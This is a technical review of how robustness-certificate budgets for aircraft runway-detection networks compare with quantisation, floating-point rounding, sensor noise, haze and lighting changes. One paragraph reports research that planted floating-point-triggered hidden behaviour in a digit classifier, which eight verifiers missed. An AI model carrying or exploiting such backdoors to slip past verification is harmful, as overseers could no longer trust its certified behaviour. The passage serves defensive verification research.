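Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one gray level somewhere, so an L-infinity ball with a radius below 1/255 around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. If the network receives 8-bit values directly, the original image is the only input it could receive that a certificate for such a ball covers.

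An L2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of one gray level in about 16,000 pixels, and a radius of 36/255 allows it in 1,296.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats pixel values as continuous while searching for an attack, then rounds them to whole gray levels. Its attacks change the images so little that rounding can undo them, so the method repairs some by adjusting one pixel at a time. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) concludes more broadly that a practical classifier includes the normalisation step and accepts only images with whole-number pixel values, so an attack on the network alone may not work on the complete system.

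Resizing can restore values between gray levels. The mean of 50 and 51 is 50.5, and a resize that doesn't round keeps that value. On the reference camera, changing one camera pixel by one gray level changes a network pixel by about 1/76.5 of a level, or 0.013. A budget of 0.15 gray levels therefore allows 11 such steps up or down in every block, so the ball contains a great many images that the camera could produce. If the software rounds after resizing, the ball no longer contains any of these images.

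If the pipeline averages 8-bit gray images, no change within the Boeing budget of 10⁻⁸ can turn a test image into another network input that the camera could produce. Averaging about 987 pixels gives steps of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁶. Some blocks include only part of a pixel at their edges, which allows finer steps, but two different averages still differ by at least about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Finer steps are possible if the conversion from colour to gray leaves fractions of a gray level.

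Rounding inside the camera also affects small changes in light. A uniform change worth 0.1 gray level pushes about one pixel in ten over a rounding threshold, which changes that pixel by a full level, and leaves the rest unchanged. Without averaging, that full-level change exceeds any L-infinity budget below one gray level. Averaging 76.5 pixels brings the change back to about 0.1 ± 0.03 level.

### Floating-point limits

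Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which also has gaps between the numbers it can represent. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that this format stores 23 bits for a number's significant digits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring numbers are therefore 2⁻²⁵ apart, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Adding 10⁻⁸ to a pixel value in this range covers only a third of the gap, so the sum rounds back to the original value. Above 0.5 the gaps are wider, so the sum rounds back there too.

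Between 0.125 and 0.25, adjacent 32-bit values are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Adding 10⁻⁸ to a pixel in this range gives a sum that rounds up to the next value, which is outside the ball. A ball with a radius of 10⁻⁸ therefore contains no other 32-bit value for any pixel brighter than 0.125, including the asphalt and paint in the reference scene.

The proofs have a related weakness, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to the robustness claims of a complete verifier. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) produced similar counterexamples for ordinary test images and proposed calculating certified radii with interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding.

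Szász and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in a network that recognises handwritten digits, triggered by the number format or by the order in which a computer adds numbers. In an environment with the trigger, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. All eight verifiers they tested, including two from the CROWN family, missed at least two of the planted behaviours. Because the behaviours were planted deliberately, these results don't measure how often rounding invalidates a certificate for a network that nobody has tampered with.

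In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false robustness certificates on three ordinary image classifiers, using a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, he found them at L2 radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the customary radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he found no 8-bit image that broke a certificate. Rounding error therefore matters little for a budget of several gray levels, but it may be as large as a budget of 10⁻⁸.

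The number format greatly affects the radii at which false certificates appear. When Murray ran the same classifiers in 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared at radii of 0.0004 to 0.009. The runway detector's L-infinity budgets of 0.0004 to 0.0008 are at the lower end of that range. The networks and certifiers differ, so this doesn't refute the detector's proofs, but it suggests that a proof at this scale should specify the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer.

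Certifiers can also contain programming errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an existing L2 certifier could underestimate the sensitivity of networks with small weights. After rescaling one network to exploit this fault, they successfully attacked 8,682 of 10,000 test images that the program had certified. Their replacement has a machine-checked proof of its code, and on a digit classifier it certified 95.74% of images, compared with 95.76% for the old program. It still assumed that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray's later certifier also accounts for the network's rounding, but so far only for simple fully connected networks.

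Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on such code and found that half of the verifiers returned a significant number of wrong verdicts. The verifiers' developers have since corrected most of these errors, but the tools can't yet handle large networks.

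### Why a full-resolution crop loses this protection

A detector that crops a window from the full image uses each camera pixel without averaging, so m is 1. An L2 radius of 0.5 at the network input is then also 0.5 at the sensor, instead of the 4.4 for an averaged input. If one camera pixel changes by 76 gray levels, the corresponding pixel in a cropped input also changes by 76, compared with about one level in an averaged input.

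Cropping also keeps the noise at full strength. Independent noise with standard deviation σ has an L2 norm of about 224σ in a 224 × 224 pixel crop, but only about 29σ after the whole reference image is averaged down to 256 × 256. With the same L2 certificate, the cropped network therefore tolerates only about an eighth as much noise per camera pixel.

The crop removes everything outside the window, so a glare spot elsewhere in the picture can't affect the second network directly. It may still affect the camera's exposure or the first network, which decides where to place the window. In a two-stage system, each network needs its own conversion.

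The value of m can also change during an approach. Valentin and colleagues' system halves the image resolution whenever the runway outgrows its 224-pixel window. With the reference camera, a runway 45 m wide would reach that size about 430 m from the threshold. Until then m is 1, and after the first halving it is 4 if the software averages pixels. Certificates for close-up and more distant images therefore correspond to different sensor budgets, even if they state the same ε.

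### Common conversion errors

Most mistakes in the conversion leave a visible sign, and a few test images are usually enough to find them.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Reading a 0–255 budget as a 0–1 budget | The budget exceeds full scale, or is 255 times larger than those of similar networks |
| Treating a normalised budget as a pixel budget | A test image changed by the stated ε differs from the original by s × ε after the normalisation is undone |
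| Multiplying an L-infinity budget by √m | A uniform brightness shift of the supposed sensor budget exceeds ε at the network input |
| Assuming full averaging when the resize reads four pixels | A single bright camera pixel has no effect at most positions |
| Undoing the tone curve before the averaging | Flat areas match, but a network pixel that is half asphalt and half paint is off by about 13 gray levels |
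| Ignoring exposure control | Areas far from an added light darken in real images but not in the calculation |
| Ignoring clipping | Many pixels sit at exactly 255, and adding light does not change them |
| Counting a ball below 1/255 as a range of 8-bit images | Every image in the ball except the original has at least one pixel value between two gray levels |

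## Comparing a budget with sensor noise

Every camera has sensor noise, so two exposures of an unchanging scene give slightly different images. A certificate with a very small budget may therefore not cover even a second exposure of the same scene.

### Sources of noise

Shot noise comes from the random arrival of photons, so better electronics can't remove it. The number of electrons in a pixel follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 5,000 electrons on average therefore has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71 electrons.

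Read noise comes from the circuits that read out and amplify the charge, and it doesn't depend on how bright the scene is. Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 gray levels.

Fixed-pattern noise is the difference in signal between pixels under the same light. Some pixels are slightly more sensitive than others, and some give a slightly higher signal in the dark. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's current standard for measuring cameras with a linear response, calls the name misleading because noise varies in time and this pattern doesn't, and describes nonuniformity as the better term. The distinction matters for a landing camera because an error caused by shot noise may disappear in the next frame, while one caused by a fixed pattern may persist.

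### How EMVA 1288 separates the sources

The standard's main method, photon transfer, needs no access to the inside of the camera. An operator lights the bare sensor evenly and takes two images at each of many brightness levels. Subtracting one image from the other cancels the fixed pattern but leaves the random noise of both, so half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of one image.

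The operator then plots this variance against the mean signal. If μ is the mean signal above the dark level, in gray levels, the model predicts a straight line:

σ² = K²σ_d² + 1/12 + Kμ.

Here K is the number of gray levels per electron, σ_d is the dark noise in electrons and 1/12 is the variance of rounding. Dark noise combines read noise with the electrons that heat releases during the exposure. The slope gives K, and the point where the line meets zero signal gives the dark noise.

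Baumer's *EMVA 1288 Summary Sheet* (2018) reports such a measurement for a camera with the same 2,448 × 2,048 format as the reference camera. At 12 bits, the slope was 0.412 gray levels per electron and the variance in the dark was 0.86. Subtracting 1/12, taking the square root and dividing by 0.412 gives 2.14 electrons, which matches the dark noise listed on the sheet. The pixels saturate at 9,544 electrons, and the best signal-to-noise ratio is 98, the square root of 9,544. In bright light, almost all of this camera's random noise is therefore shot noise.

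The method assumes that noise is independent from pixel to pixel. EMVA warns that denoising, sharpening and colour interpolation break this assumption. They also break the previous section's rule for averaging noise, because errors in neighbouring pixels no longer cancel as well.

### The reference camera at half scale

At half scale, each pixel of the reference camera collects 5,000 electrons. The table combines this signal with the dark noise and nonuniformity that Baumer measured.

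| Source | Changes between images? | Electrons | Gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | Yes | 70.7 | 1.80 |
| Dark noise | Yes | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Yes | 11.3 | 0.29 |
| Uneven sensitivity (0.64%) | No | 32 | 0.82 |
| Uneven dark signal | No | 0.7 | 0.02 |

The standard deviations of independent noise sources add as squares, so the three sources that change between images combine to 71.6 electrons, barely more than shot noise alone. The calculations below therefore use only shot noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0071 on the scale from 0 to 1.

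Noise can differ in other sensors. Baumer's *EMVA 1288 Summary Sheet* (2022) covers a polarising version of the same sensor, whose sensitivity varies by 1.75% between pixels. At half scale that is 88 electrons, more than the shot noise. Shot noise at half scale is 1/√(2S) of full scale, where S is the saturation capacity in electrons. The conventional silicon sensors in Basler's *EMVA Data Overview* saturate at between 2,800 and 33,800 electrons, so their shot noise at half scale ranges from 3.4 down to 1.0 gray levels. The same list includes a shortwave-infrared sensor with a dark noise of 232 electrons, nearly three times its shot noise at half scale.

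Noise of five standard deviations is very rare in any one pixel, but the reference camera has five million pixels, so the largest deviation in an image is typically about 5.3 standard deviations, or 0.037, which is 9.5 gray levels. About 46 pixels in each image deviate by more than 8/255. The L2 norm of the noise is 0.0071 × √5,013,504, or about 16. L2 budgets of 0.5 and 36/255 at the network input correspond to 4.4 and 1.2 at the sensor, both smaller than the noise.

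Averaging down to 256 × 256 reduces the standard deviation to just over 0.0008. The largest deviation is then about 0.0035, or 0.9 gray levels, and the L2 norm is about 0.21. This has a different result for each budget:

- The L-infinity budget of 0.0004, at which the Airbus runway detector passed on 97.2% of boxes, is about a ninth of the largest deviation. Roughly six in ten network pixels exceed it in a typical image.
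- The customary L-infinity budget of 8/255 is about nine times the largest deviation, so it easily contains the noise.
- The L2 budget of 0.5 contains the noise, but 36/255, or 0.141, does not.

The L2 results hold for practically every exposure. The norm combines tens of thousands of independent errors, so it varies by only about 0.3% from one image to the next. A certificate with an L2 radius of 0.5 around a noise-free image would therefore cover the shot noise with near certainty. If the original image is also a noisy photograph, the L2 distance between the two exposures is √2 times larger, or 0.29, which is still within the radius.

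In a full-resolution crop of 224 × 224 pixels, the noise has an L2 norm of 1.6, more than three times the larger L2 budget. The noise exceeds 8/255 in at least one pixel in about 37% of crops.

### The Boeing pipeline and a dim scene

Kouvaros and colleagues give no sensor data for the Boeing camera. If its pixels were like those of the reference camera and the resize averaged all of the roughly 987 pixels in each block, the standard deviation at half scale would be about 0.0002. The largest deviation would be about 0.0009, which is about 90,000 times the proved budget of 10⁻⁸. The system would have to average about 8 billion exposures of the same scene to bring it down to that budget. If the resize read only four pixels per block, the largest deviation would be about 0.014.

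Under full averaging, about nine in ten noisy images would lie inside the larger ball that the verifier tested, which has a radius of 10⁻³. At that radius, the verifier found counterexamples for eight of the 20 images.

A dim scene has less noise than a bright one, but the noise is a larger fraction of the signal. At 100 electrons per pixel, shot noise is 10 electrons, which is a tenth of the signal but only a quarter of a gray level. Rounding to whole gray levels adds more noise than that. If the camera's gain stays fixed, the noise is therefore a smaller fraction of a pixel budget than in daylight.

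Automatic gain reverses this. If the camera can't expose for longer and instead amplifies the signal 50 times to return the image to half scale, it also amplifies the shot and dark noise. The noise rises to 0.051, or 13 gray levels, about seven times that of a bright scene with the same average pixel value.

| Image | Standard deviation | Largest deviation | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference camera, 5,000 electrons | 0.0071 | 0.037 | 16 |
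| The same, averaged to 256 × 256 | 0.0008 | 0.0035 | 0.21 |
| Boeing pipeline, 5,000 electrons, fully averaged | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.025 |
| Reference camera, 100 electrons, amplified | 0.051 | 0.28 | 114 |
| The same, averaged to 256 × 256 | 0.0058 | 0.026 | 1.5 |
| Boeing pipeline, 100 electrons, amplified and averaged | 0.0016 | 0.0066 | 0.18 |

In the dim, amplified scene, the reference camera's averaged noise is three times the L2 budget of 0.5. A certificate that covers sensor noise by day may therefore not cover it at dusk, even if the two images look equally bright.

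### Why noise outside the ball may be harmless

A certificate guarantees nothing about images outside its ball, but the network may still be correct on most of them. To see why, suppose a network computes a linear score Σ wᵢxᵢ from n pixel values and makes an error if the score falls by more than a certain margin.

The worst change within an L-infinity budget ε moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every contribution pushes the score the same way. The total shift is

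ε × Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

Random noise has no such coordination. Its contributions mostly cancel, and the score shifts with a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σwᵢ²) = σ‖w‖₂.

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is between 1 and √n. It is 1 if the score depends on a single pixel, and √n if all the weights have the same magnitude. For an input of 256 × 256 pixels, √n is 256.

Two linear scores with the same certified budget can have very different error rates under sensor noise, one intolerable and the other negligible. Suppose both fail just beyond an L-infinity budget of 0.0004, and the images contain the reference camera's averaged noise of 0.0008. If a score depends on a single pixel, its margin is only half a standard deviation of the noise, so about 31% of noisy images cause an error. If it spreads its weight evenly over the whole image, its margin is about 128 standard deviations, and noise practically never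 causes an error.

Real networks aren't linear, and the way a network reports its output can also create small margins. When two neighbouring heatmap pixels in the Boeing network have almost the same score, slight noise could reverse their order. That would break the property that Kouvaros and colleagues tried to prove, although the key point would move by only one pixel.

### Evidence from image classifiers

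Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied this gap in ordinary image classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, they proved that a change in a random direction must be about √n times as large, in the L2 norm, as the smallest change that alters the label. For a nonlinear network, the proof requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat around the image.

They also studied partly random perturbations, choosing k patterns at random and then searching for the worst combination of them. The factor falls from √n to √(n/k). If k is 1% of n, the perturbation needs to be only 10 times as large as the worst-case one, and it may still be invisible. Mostly random noise can therefore be harmful if something selects its worst form.

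Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four combinations of network and dataset, averaging each result over 1,000 images. For k down to 1% of n, the measured sizes were on average within 10% of the prediction. The evidence is weaker for purely random noise, where k is 1, because the flatness condition becomes stricter as k shrinks, and their rough estimate of the curvature supported that condition only for k down to about 0.1% of n.

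In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) derived similar results for other kinds of noise and found that they accurately predicted the behaviour of deep networks. However, the √n factor for linear classifiers assumes randomly chosen weights, and a network trained to find thin runway edges might concentrate its weight on far fewer pixels.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the relationship in the other direction, to predict the nearest error from the error rate in noise. For a linear classifier that fails on a fraction p of noisy copies of an image, the L2 distance to the nearest error is

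d = −σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 1% of copies fail at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a typical L2 norm of 5.54, more than 20 times as much.

They then tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each image, they found the noise level that caused errors in 1% of noisy copies and ran an attack to find a nearby error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The largest departure came from a network trained to resist attacks, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

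The fit is looser for individual images. In one ImageNet example, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at one wrong label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024, about ten times closer than predicted. The attacks may also have missed closer errors, so the true agreement could be worse.

Ford and colleagues concluded that errors in noise and errors under attack are two signs of the same phenomenon. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) complicates this view, using an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary between classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also found hard, but attacks produced errors almost everywhere. Limiting attacks to realistic images cut these errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar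 effect. Noise and attacks are clearly related, but a low error rate on ordinary images doesn't imply that there are no errors near those images.

If the linear formula holds for the Boeing network, an error would have to lie within an L2 distance of about 0.0007 for the noise calculated above for a bright scene to cause errors in one image in 1,000. The verifier's ball of radius 10⁻³ extends to an L2 distance of 0.112, about 160 times as far. The counterexamples found in that ball are therefore poor evidence that ordinary noise would cause the network to make errors. Nobody seems to have tested the formula on a runway network, and a direct test with simulated noise would be more informative.

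### What "white noise" means

White noise is random and has a flat power spectrum, so it is equally strong at every spatial frequency, from gradual shading to fine speckle. EMVA uses the term this way for sensor noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Someone who knows the noise's standard deviation can calculate how often a deviation of a given size will occur.

The L-infinity ball that Kouvaros and colleagues call white noise assigns no probabilities to the patterns it contains, so a pattern that would never occur by chance counts as much as faint speckle. The ball also contains uniform brightness shifts, which are about as far from white noise as a pattern can be because all their power is at zero frequency.

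The budget determines how much of the camera's noise the ball contains, although the label also suggests that the ball contains all of it. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite L-infinity ball contains all of it, and a ball with a radius of 10⁻⁸ contains practically none.

Elboher and colleagues discuss shot noise and thermal noise when they interpret the taxiing classifier's results for the L-infinity ball. Their smallest nonzero budget was 0.05. At half scale, the reference camera's shot noise would be less than half that budget, reaching about 0.024 in a 32 × 32 image without averaging and about 0.0034 if the resize averaged blocks of 7 × 7 pixels. The 235 images proved robust at 0.05 are therefore certified against this noise. The 325 images with counterexamples aren't shown to be vulnerable to it, because the counterexamples may need changes much larger than the noise. Labelling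 the budget as sensor noise makes the classifier look weaker than the evidence suggests.

### What a claim about noise would state

A probabilistic claim would replace "for every image in the ball" with a noise model and an error rate. For example, the claim might be that at 5,000 electrons per pixel, with a dark noise of 2 electrons and no amplification, the probability that any runway corner moves by more than one pixel is at most 10⁻⁵ per frame, with 95% confidence. It would also need to specify which images it covers and any processing that makes the noise correlated.

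The simplest way to support such a claim is to run the network on many simulated noisy copies of each image. If none of N independent copies fails, the error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 copies without a failure, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ would take about 3 billion. Even at an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per frame, a one-minute approach at 30 frames per second would have a 1.8% chance of at least one failure, if failures were independent.

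Certificates could reduce testing. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about Gaussian noise that holds for any classifier. It implies that if at least half of the noisy copies of an image have a certified L2 radius of r or more, the error rate in that noise is at most Φ(−r/σ), the probability that a normal variable falls more than r/σ standard deviations below its mean. The certificates have to be for the noisy copies, not the clean image.

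With the reference camera's averaged noise of about 0.0008, an L2 radius of 0.004 would be enough to limit the error rate to about one in 3 million. That radius is one gray level for the entire image, a fiftieth of the L2 norm of the noise. The runway detector's proofs imply L2 radii of 0.0004 to 0.0008. Even if the proofs held for noisy copies, these radii would only limit the error rate to between 31% and 16%.

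Certifiers that add their own random noise still give a guarantee for every image in a ball. The probability attached to that guarantee describes confidence in the sampling.

For aircraft position, the closest existing example is *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, which starts from noise in the key points rather than in the pixels. It calculates how large a position error could go undetected, a limit proportional to the standard deviation of the key-point noise. At 1 km from the runway, the limit along the flight path falls from over 400 m with four key points to about 32 m with 20. Connecting this result to a camera's data sheet would still require measuring how much the key points move when the pixels contain realistic noise.

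## Comparing a budget with haze, fog and changing daylight

Haze changes almost every pixel that shows the ground, often by far more than sensor noise does. But the change is regular, because it depends mostly on one number, the density of the haze.

### The haze equation

Air between a camera and a surface removes part of the surface's light and adds daylight scattered from other directions. The standard equation for a hazy image combines the two effects:

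I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

- I is the pixel value that the camera records.
- J is the value the same surface would give with no air in between.
- t is the transmission, the fraction of the surface's light that reaches the camera.
- A is the value of a pixel that receives only airlight, such as one showing the sky just above a hazy horizon.
- d is the distance to the surface in kilometres.
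- β is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which the air removes light per kilometre.

The meteorological optical range (MOR) is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, so β = ln 20 / MOR, or about 3/MOR. The equation assumes that the haze is equally dense and evenly lit along the whole path. Applying it directly to pixel values also requires a linear camera with a fixed exposure.

### A runway pixel seen from 3 km

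Suppose the reference camera is 3 km from a patch of asphalt (J = 0.2), and A is 0.8. On a very clear day with a visibility of 50 km, t is exp(−0.18), or 0.835, and the pixel's value is 0.299. When visibility drops to 10 km, t falls to 0.407 and the value rises to 0.556, an increase of about 0.26, or 66 gray levels.

Haze darkens white paint instead, because the paint is brighter than the airlight. At the same distance, it falls from 0.967 to 0.881, a loss of 22 gray levels. Because haze brightens dark pixels and darkens light ones, a certificate for uniform brightness shifts doesn't cover it.

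If half the frame changes as much as the asphalt, the L2 norm of the change is about 407 at the sensor and 47 at the network input. The network-input norm is more than 90 times the customary L2 budget of 0.5. The table shows how far visibility could fall from 50 km before the change in the asphalt pixel reaches each budget. The L2 rows again assume that half the frame changes equally.

| Budget at the network input | Lowest visibility covered |
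|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 37 km |
| L-infinity 0.0004 (Airbus runway detector) | 49.8 km |
| L-infinity 10⁻⁸ (Boeing key-point network) | 5.5 mm short of 50 km |
| L2 0.5 | 48.5 km |
| L2 36/255 | 49.6 km |

The first row overstates what the budget covers for a network that receives the whole frame, because an L-infinity budget limits the change at every pixel. As visibility falls, the pixels showing dark hills about 16 km away would change faster than those showing the runway. With the hills in view, 8/255 covers a fall in visibility only to about 43 km.

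### Official visibility limits

Pilots may fly by sight in much worse conditions than these. In most airspace, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the minimum visibility for visual flight at 5 km for altitudes below 3,050 m and 8 km for altitudes above it. Routine airport weather reports in the international format code every visibility of 10 km or more as 9999. The whole change of 66 gray levels therefore falls under that one code, and an operator couldn't tell from the report whether visibility had dropped below the 37 km that a budget of 8/255 covers.

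| Visibility (MOR) | Meaning | Asphalt change since 50 km | Paint minus asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | Starting point | 0 | 170 |
| 37 km | Limit of 8/255 | 8 | 160 |
| 10 km | Top of the reporting scale | 66 | 83 |
| 8 km | Visual flight, 3,050 m and above | 78 | 66 |
| 5 km | Visual flight, below 3,050 m | 103 | 34 |
| 800 m | Category I instrument approach | 128 | under 0.01 |

The last two columns are in gray levels, at a distance of 3 km. Even at the lower limit for visual flight, paint and asphalt differ by 34 gray levels, many times the shot noise, so a lack of information in the image does not explain a network's failure there.

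In thick fog, the image does lose the contrast between runway paint and asphalt, which drops below one gray level at about 1.8 times the MOR. A Category I approach, the least demanding kind of precision approach, allows the pilot to descend to 60 m before seeing the runway or its lights, and requires a visibility of 800 m or a runway visual range of 550 m. Runway visual range is the distance at which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights, so it depends on the lights as well as the air. On a 3° approach that crosses the threshold at 15 m, an aircraft at 60 m is about 860 m from the threshold. If the MOR is also 550 m, paint and asphalt then differ by only about two gray levels. At that point pilots rely on the approach lights, and a camera system would have to as well.

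### When a contrast test is a haze test

With μ for the fixed value, the contrast formula from the Airbus taxiing study is x′ = μ + c(x − μ). Multiplying it out gives

x′ = cx + (1 − c)μ.

This is the equation for uniform haze, where μ is the airlight A and c is the transmission t. It also converts one haze level into another if c is the new transmission divided by the old. For the asphalt at 3 km, reducing visibility from 50 to 10 km gives c = 0.407/0.835, or 0.49.

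The choice of μ determines which physical change the test represents. Elboher and colleagues set μ to 0.2585, and the Boeing study in effect set it to zero. With c at 0.49, the three versions change the 50 km image by these numbers of gray levels:

| Fixed value μ | Asphalt | Paint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (airlight) | +66 | −22 |
| 0.2585 (image mean) | −5 | −93 |
| 0 | −39 | −127 |

All three reduce the difference between paint and asphalt equally, but only the first brightens the asphalt. The Airbus version differs from bright haze by a uniform shift of 71 gray levels. Separate proofs for contrast and brightness don't cover haze, because haze changes both at once. A test with μ at zero represents a shorter exposure, and could also represent haze on a dark night, when the air has almost no light to scatter.

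Elboher and colleagues model contrast by adding an input layer with a single neuron, c, in front of the network, and treat μ as a constant. Setting μ to the airlight is a small change that would let the same procedure certify robustness to uniform haze.

### Haze over a real approach

Haze is uniform across an image only if everything in view is equally far from the camera. On an approach, the ground in front of the runway might be 1 km away, the threshold 3 km and the far end of the runway 6 km. When visibility falls from 50 to 10 km, asphalt at these distances brightens by 31, 66 and 81 gray levels. The corresponding values of c are 0.79, 0.49 and 0.24, so no single value fits all three distances.

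The same haze also has less effect as the aircraft gets closer. Bougacha and colleagues define the approach as the stretch from 6,000 to 280 m before the threshold. At a visibility of 10 km, transmission to the threshold rises from 0.17 at the start of the approach to 0.92 at the end. A single ε can therefore correspond to very different changes in visibility. For asphalt at the threshold, a budget of 8/255 covers a fall in visibility from 50 km to 41 km at the start of the approach and from 50 km to 12 km at the end.

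On flat ground, the aircraft's height and the camera angle fix the distance to the ground shown in each pixel, so β and A still determine the whole image. But pixel values follow exponential curves as β changes, and a verifier that uses linear bounds would have to enclose those curves. Fog is also often layered, so visibility measured beside the runway may not apply along the sloping path to the aircraft.

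### Certificates for haze and fog

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) certified image classifiers against uniform haze, using the same equation with a haze level ε in place of 1 − t. They extended Marabou, the verifier later used in the Airbus taxiing study, and applied it to two small networks that read speed-limit signs in 32 × 32 pixel images. For six example signs, the lowest haze level that caused an error was between 0.225 and 0.830, and the lowest L-infinity budget that did so was between 0.002 and 0.010, or about 0.5 to 2.5 gray levels.

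The L-infinity limits predicted haze tolerance poorly. One sign had an L-infinity limit of 0.002 on both networks, but one network tolerated haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another sign, the network with the smaller L-infinity limit tolerated more haze. If the same is true of runway networks, ranking them by certified ε could favour the one that tolerates less haze.

Converting a haze level to a visibility also requires the distance to the object. For a sign 50 m away, levels of 0.225 and 0.830 correspond to visibilities of about 590 m and 85 m. For a runway 3 km away, the same levels correspond to 35 km and 5 km.

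Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, certified small steering networks for fog, night and low sun in a driving simulator. At each position along a road, they rendered one clear image and one in the adverse condition, then used the CROWN verifier to check every blend of the two. The blends differ only in the strength s, which runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (the full condition). A network passed if its average steering error along the route stayed within a limit derived from the lane width. On a simulated highway, every verdict matched what the car did when the network drove it.

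On a second road, one network's calculated steering error was higher in partial fog than in full fog. It was 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41 but 0.69 times the limit in full fog, so a check of full fog alone would have passed the network. Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the car left its lane on every foggy lap. The explanation is incomplete because those laps were in full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit. By contrast, Paterson and colleagues found that formal proofs and ordinary tests gave the same haze thresholds for all 30 signs they compared.

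Blending has another weakness when an image shows ground at different distances. Suppose the full condition is haze with a visibility of 10 km. In a half-strength blend, ground 1 km away looks as it would at a visibility of 22 km, and ground 6 km away as it would at 33 km. No uniform haze produces both, so a failure at an intermediate strength may occur only in an image the camera would never record.

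Ghalan and colleagues also tried the haze equation itself but abandoned it. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation in pixel values on the road, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. Any certificate based on the equation may therefore not reflect how a network responds to fog, although this comparison used simulated rather than real fog.

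For weather with no simple formula, such as snow, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains a generative network to produce the altered images and verifies the classifier over that network's outputs. The experiments use handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Such a proof covers only the weather effects that the generative network has learned to produce. Nobody appears to have published a fog or haze certificate for a runway network.

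### Sun, exposure and rain

Other conditions differ in how many pixels they change, by how much, and in how many independent ways. The examples below use the reference scene without haze. Their values are illustrative, except for the exposure factor of 0.4, which comes from the driving study *Lost in Fog* (2026).

| Condition | Pixels changed | Change in gray levels | Independent quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
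| Exposure cut to 0.4 | All | Asphalt −31, paint −153 | 1 |
| Sun sinks from 40° to 10°, fixed exposure | All sunlit ground | Asphalt −37, paint −186 | 2 or 3, plus shadows |
| Cloud shadow that lets 30% of the light through | Those in the shadow | Asphalt −36, paint −179 | Depth, position and outline |
| Sun glare that adds 0.1 | All not yet saturated | Asphalt +26, paint 0 | Strength and the sun's position |
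| 50 drops on the lens, each 100 pixels wide | About 8% | Up to 204 | At least 150 |

All of these exceed a budget of 8/255, but the first is easy to certify directly, as a contrast test with μ set to zero. The largest such change in the Boeing proofs was 5%, or about a fourteenth of a stop (one stop doubles the light). An ordinary exposure adjustment of a third of a stop is far larger.

Exposure control also changes how haze affects the image. Suppose the sky fills half the frame at a brightness of 0.8 and asphalt at 3 km fills the rest. When visibility falls from 50 to 10 km, a camera that holds the average brightness constant shortens its exposure by 19%. The asphalt then brightens by 39 gray levels instead of 66, but the sky, which haze alone would leave unchanged, darkens by 39. A certificate for haze at a fixed exposure wouldn't cover this image.

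Low sun is harder to describe because a uniform brightness shift doesn't represent it. The direct light on level ground is proportional to the sine of the sun's elevation angle, so it weakens as the sun gets lower. Exposure control can compensate for most of that loss, but it can't remove the long shadows of buildings and hills. In Ghalan and colleagues' simulations, low sun changed the images of one road more than fog or night did, because it put the whole road in the shadow of the terrain. Their night condition wasn't a uniform shift either, since it brightened about a quarter of the pixels, where the headlights shone, and darkened the rest.

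Sunlight can be described by a few quantities. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) varies ambient and directed light in tests of a simulated landing system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 m. A contract is a limit on the perception error under stated conditions. Because the method adjusts this limit using sampled images, it gives weaker assurance than a proof covering every light setting.

Drops on the lens involve far more independent quantities. Each drop has its own position, size and shape, and acts as a small lens that replaces part of the picture with a distorted view of another part. The blending method also failed for rain, because the simulator draws rain with a random element that differs from frame to frame. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), which presents a dataset of drone images, reports that rain and night can't be reproduced analytically because they depend on the light sources, reflections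 and materials in each scene.

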